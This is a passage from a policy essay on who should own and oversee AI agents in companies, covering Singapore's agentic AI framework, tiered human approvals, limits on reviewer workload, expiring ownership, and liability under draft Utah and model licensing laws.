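Singapore's official guidance for companies using AI agents combines several kinds of ownership. Its digital ministry announced the framework in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The framework says companies should choose suitable tasks for agents, limit their autonomy and their access to tools and data, and define important points at which a person must approve their actions (FutureCIO, *Singapore unveils new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*).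 Each agent should have a supervising user or department that authorises its actions, according to the law firm CMS (*Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*). Organisations should also allocate responsibilities clearly, internally and with outside parties.

This is sensible advice, but a supervising department brings back the problem of many hands, and too many approval points bring back approval fatigue.

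The best way to limit the number of approvals is to match scrutiny to consequences. The retailer could check a sample of summary reports, have someone sign for code changes, hold emails to outsiders until a person approves them, and bar agents from changing access settings. Software can apply these tiers without assessing how dangerous an action is, because it only has to recognise an external address or a change of permissions.

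The type of action is only a rough guide to its consequences, though. One line in the import job could delete the whole price list, and a thousand slightly wrong reports might do more harm than one bad email. Staff may also be tempted to put work in a lighter tier to save time, so the people who would do the reviewing shouldn't choose the tier.

A company could also cap the amount of unreviewed work waiting for each owner. This would be better than capping the number of agents per owner, which would be simple to enforce but would ignore how much each agent produces. One agent might produce two artifacts a week while another produces hundreds a night and creates sub-agents to help. If the engineer has 90 minutes a day and needs ten minutes per artifact, she can review nine. Her agents could pause whenever nine artifacts were waiting for her review. Artifacts in lighter tiers wouldn't count,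 so agents could keep doing low-risk work. The main danger is that she would approve artifacts quickly to get the agents moving again, or that the company would appoint extra owners who had no time either.

Ownership could also expire unless the owner renewed it, but the agent would have to lose its permissions at the same time, or it would carry on without an owner. Utah's agreement with Nolla works roughly this way. It lasts 12 months, and the company needs an extension to continue under it.

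The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model state law with the opposite default. It would license companies to provide medical care through AI without human supervision of each case. If a state took more than 90 days to decide on an application, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. This rule lets an agent start if officials are too busy to review the application, whereas an expiry rule makes it stop if its owner is too busy to renew it. Stopping is usually the safer mistake, unless patients or suppliers depend on the agent.

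Expiry works less well for artifacts. Letting the access setting lapse after a night would have limited the damage. But the retailer cannot let its import job lapse just because nobody renewed the ownership, so someone would have to take over the job.

### Whether limits are too remote from outcomes

If people own only an agent's limits, they may be too far removed from a particular outcome to meaningfully own it. A patient whose skin reacts badly wants to know why the app chose that cream for her. Whoever approved the list of treatments can explain why the cream is on it, but not why she received it. A company might prefer this arrangement because no employee would have to answer for individual mistakes.

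One reply is that setting the limits was often the last human decision that could have prevented the harm. Utah's draft law largely fits this view. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, the draft treats whoever controls the system as a health-care provider, whom patients can sue for malpractice. According to Nonalgorithmic, this covers the developer and anyone else with the right or ability to configure, restrict or switch off the system. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them.

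Owners of limits can also take responsibility for the mistakes those limits allow. If the head of supplier pricing lets agents send 1,000 emails a month and expects 1% of them to contain an error, the retailer has accepted about ten errors a month. It should have someone ready to correct them and money set aside for suppliers who lose out. This works for frequent, inexpensive mistakes. It would not excuse a leak of customers' data, which the limits should have prevented.

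The reply is most convincing when limits largely determine the outcome. Nolla's app can choose only from treatments that people have already approved, so the owner of that list has considered every treatment a patient could get, even if nobody has reviewed each patient's case. The retailer's coding agent, however, can write almost any program that passes its tests. Its limits determine which files it can change but very little about what it writes in them, so someone still has to answer for the code.
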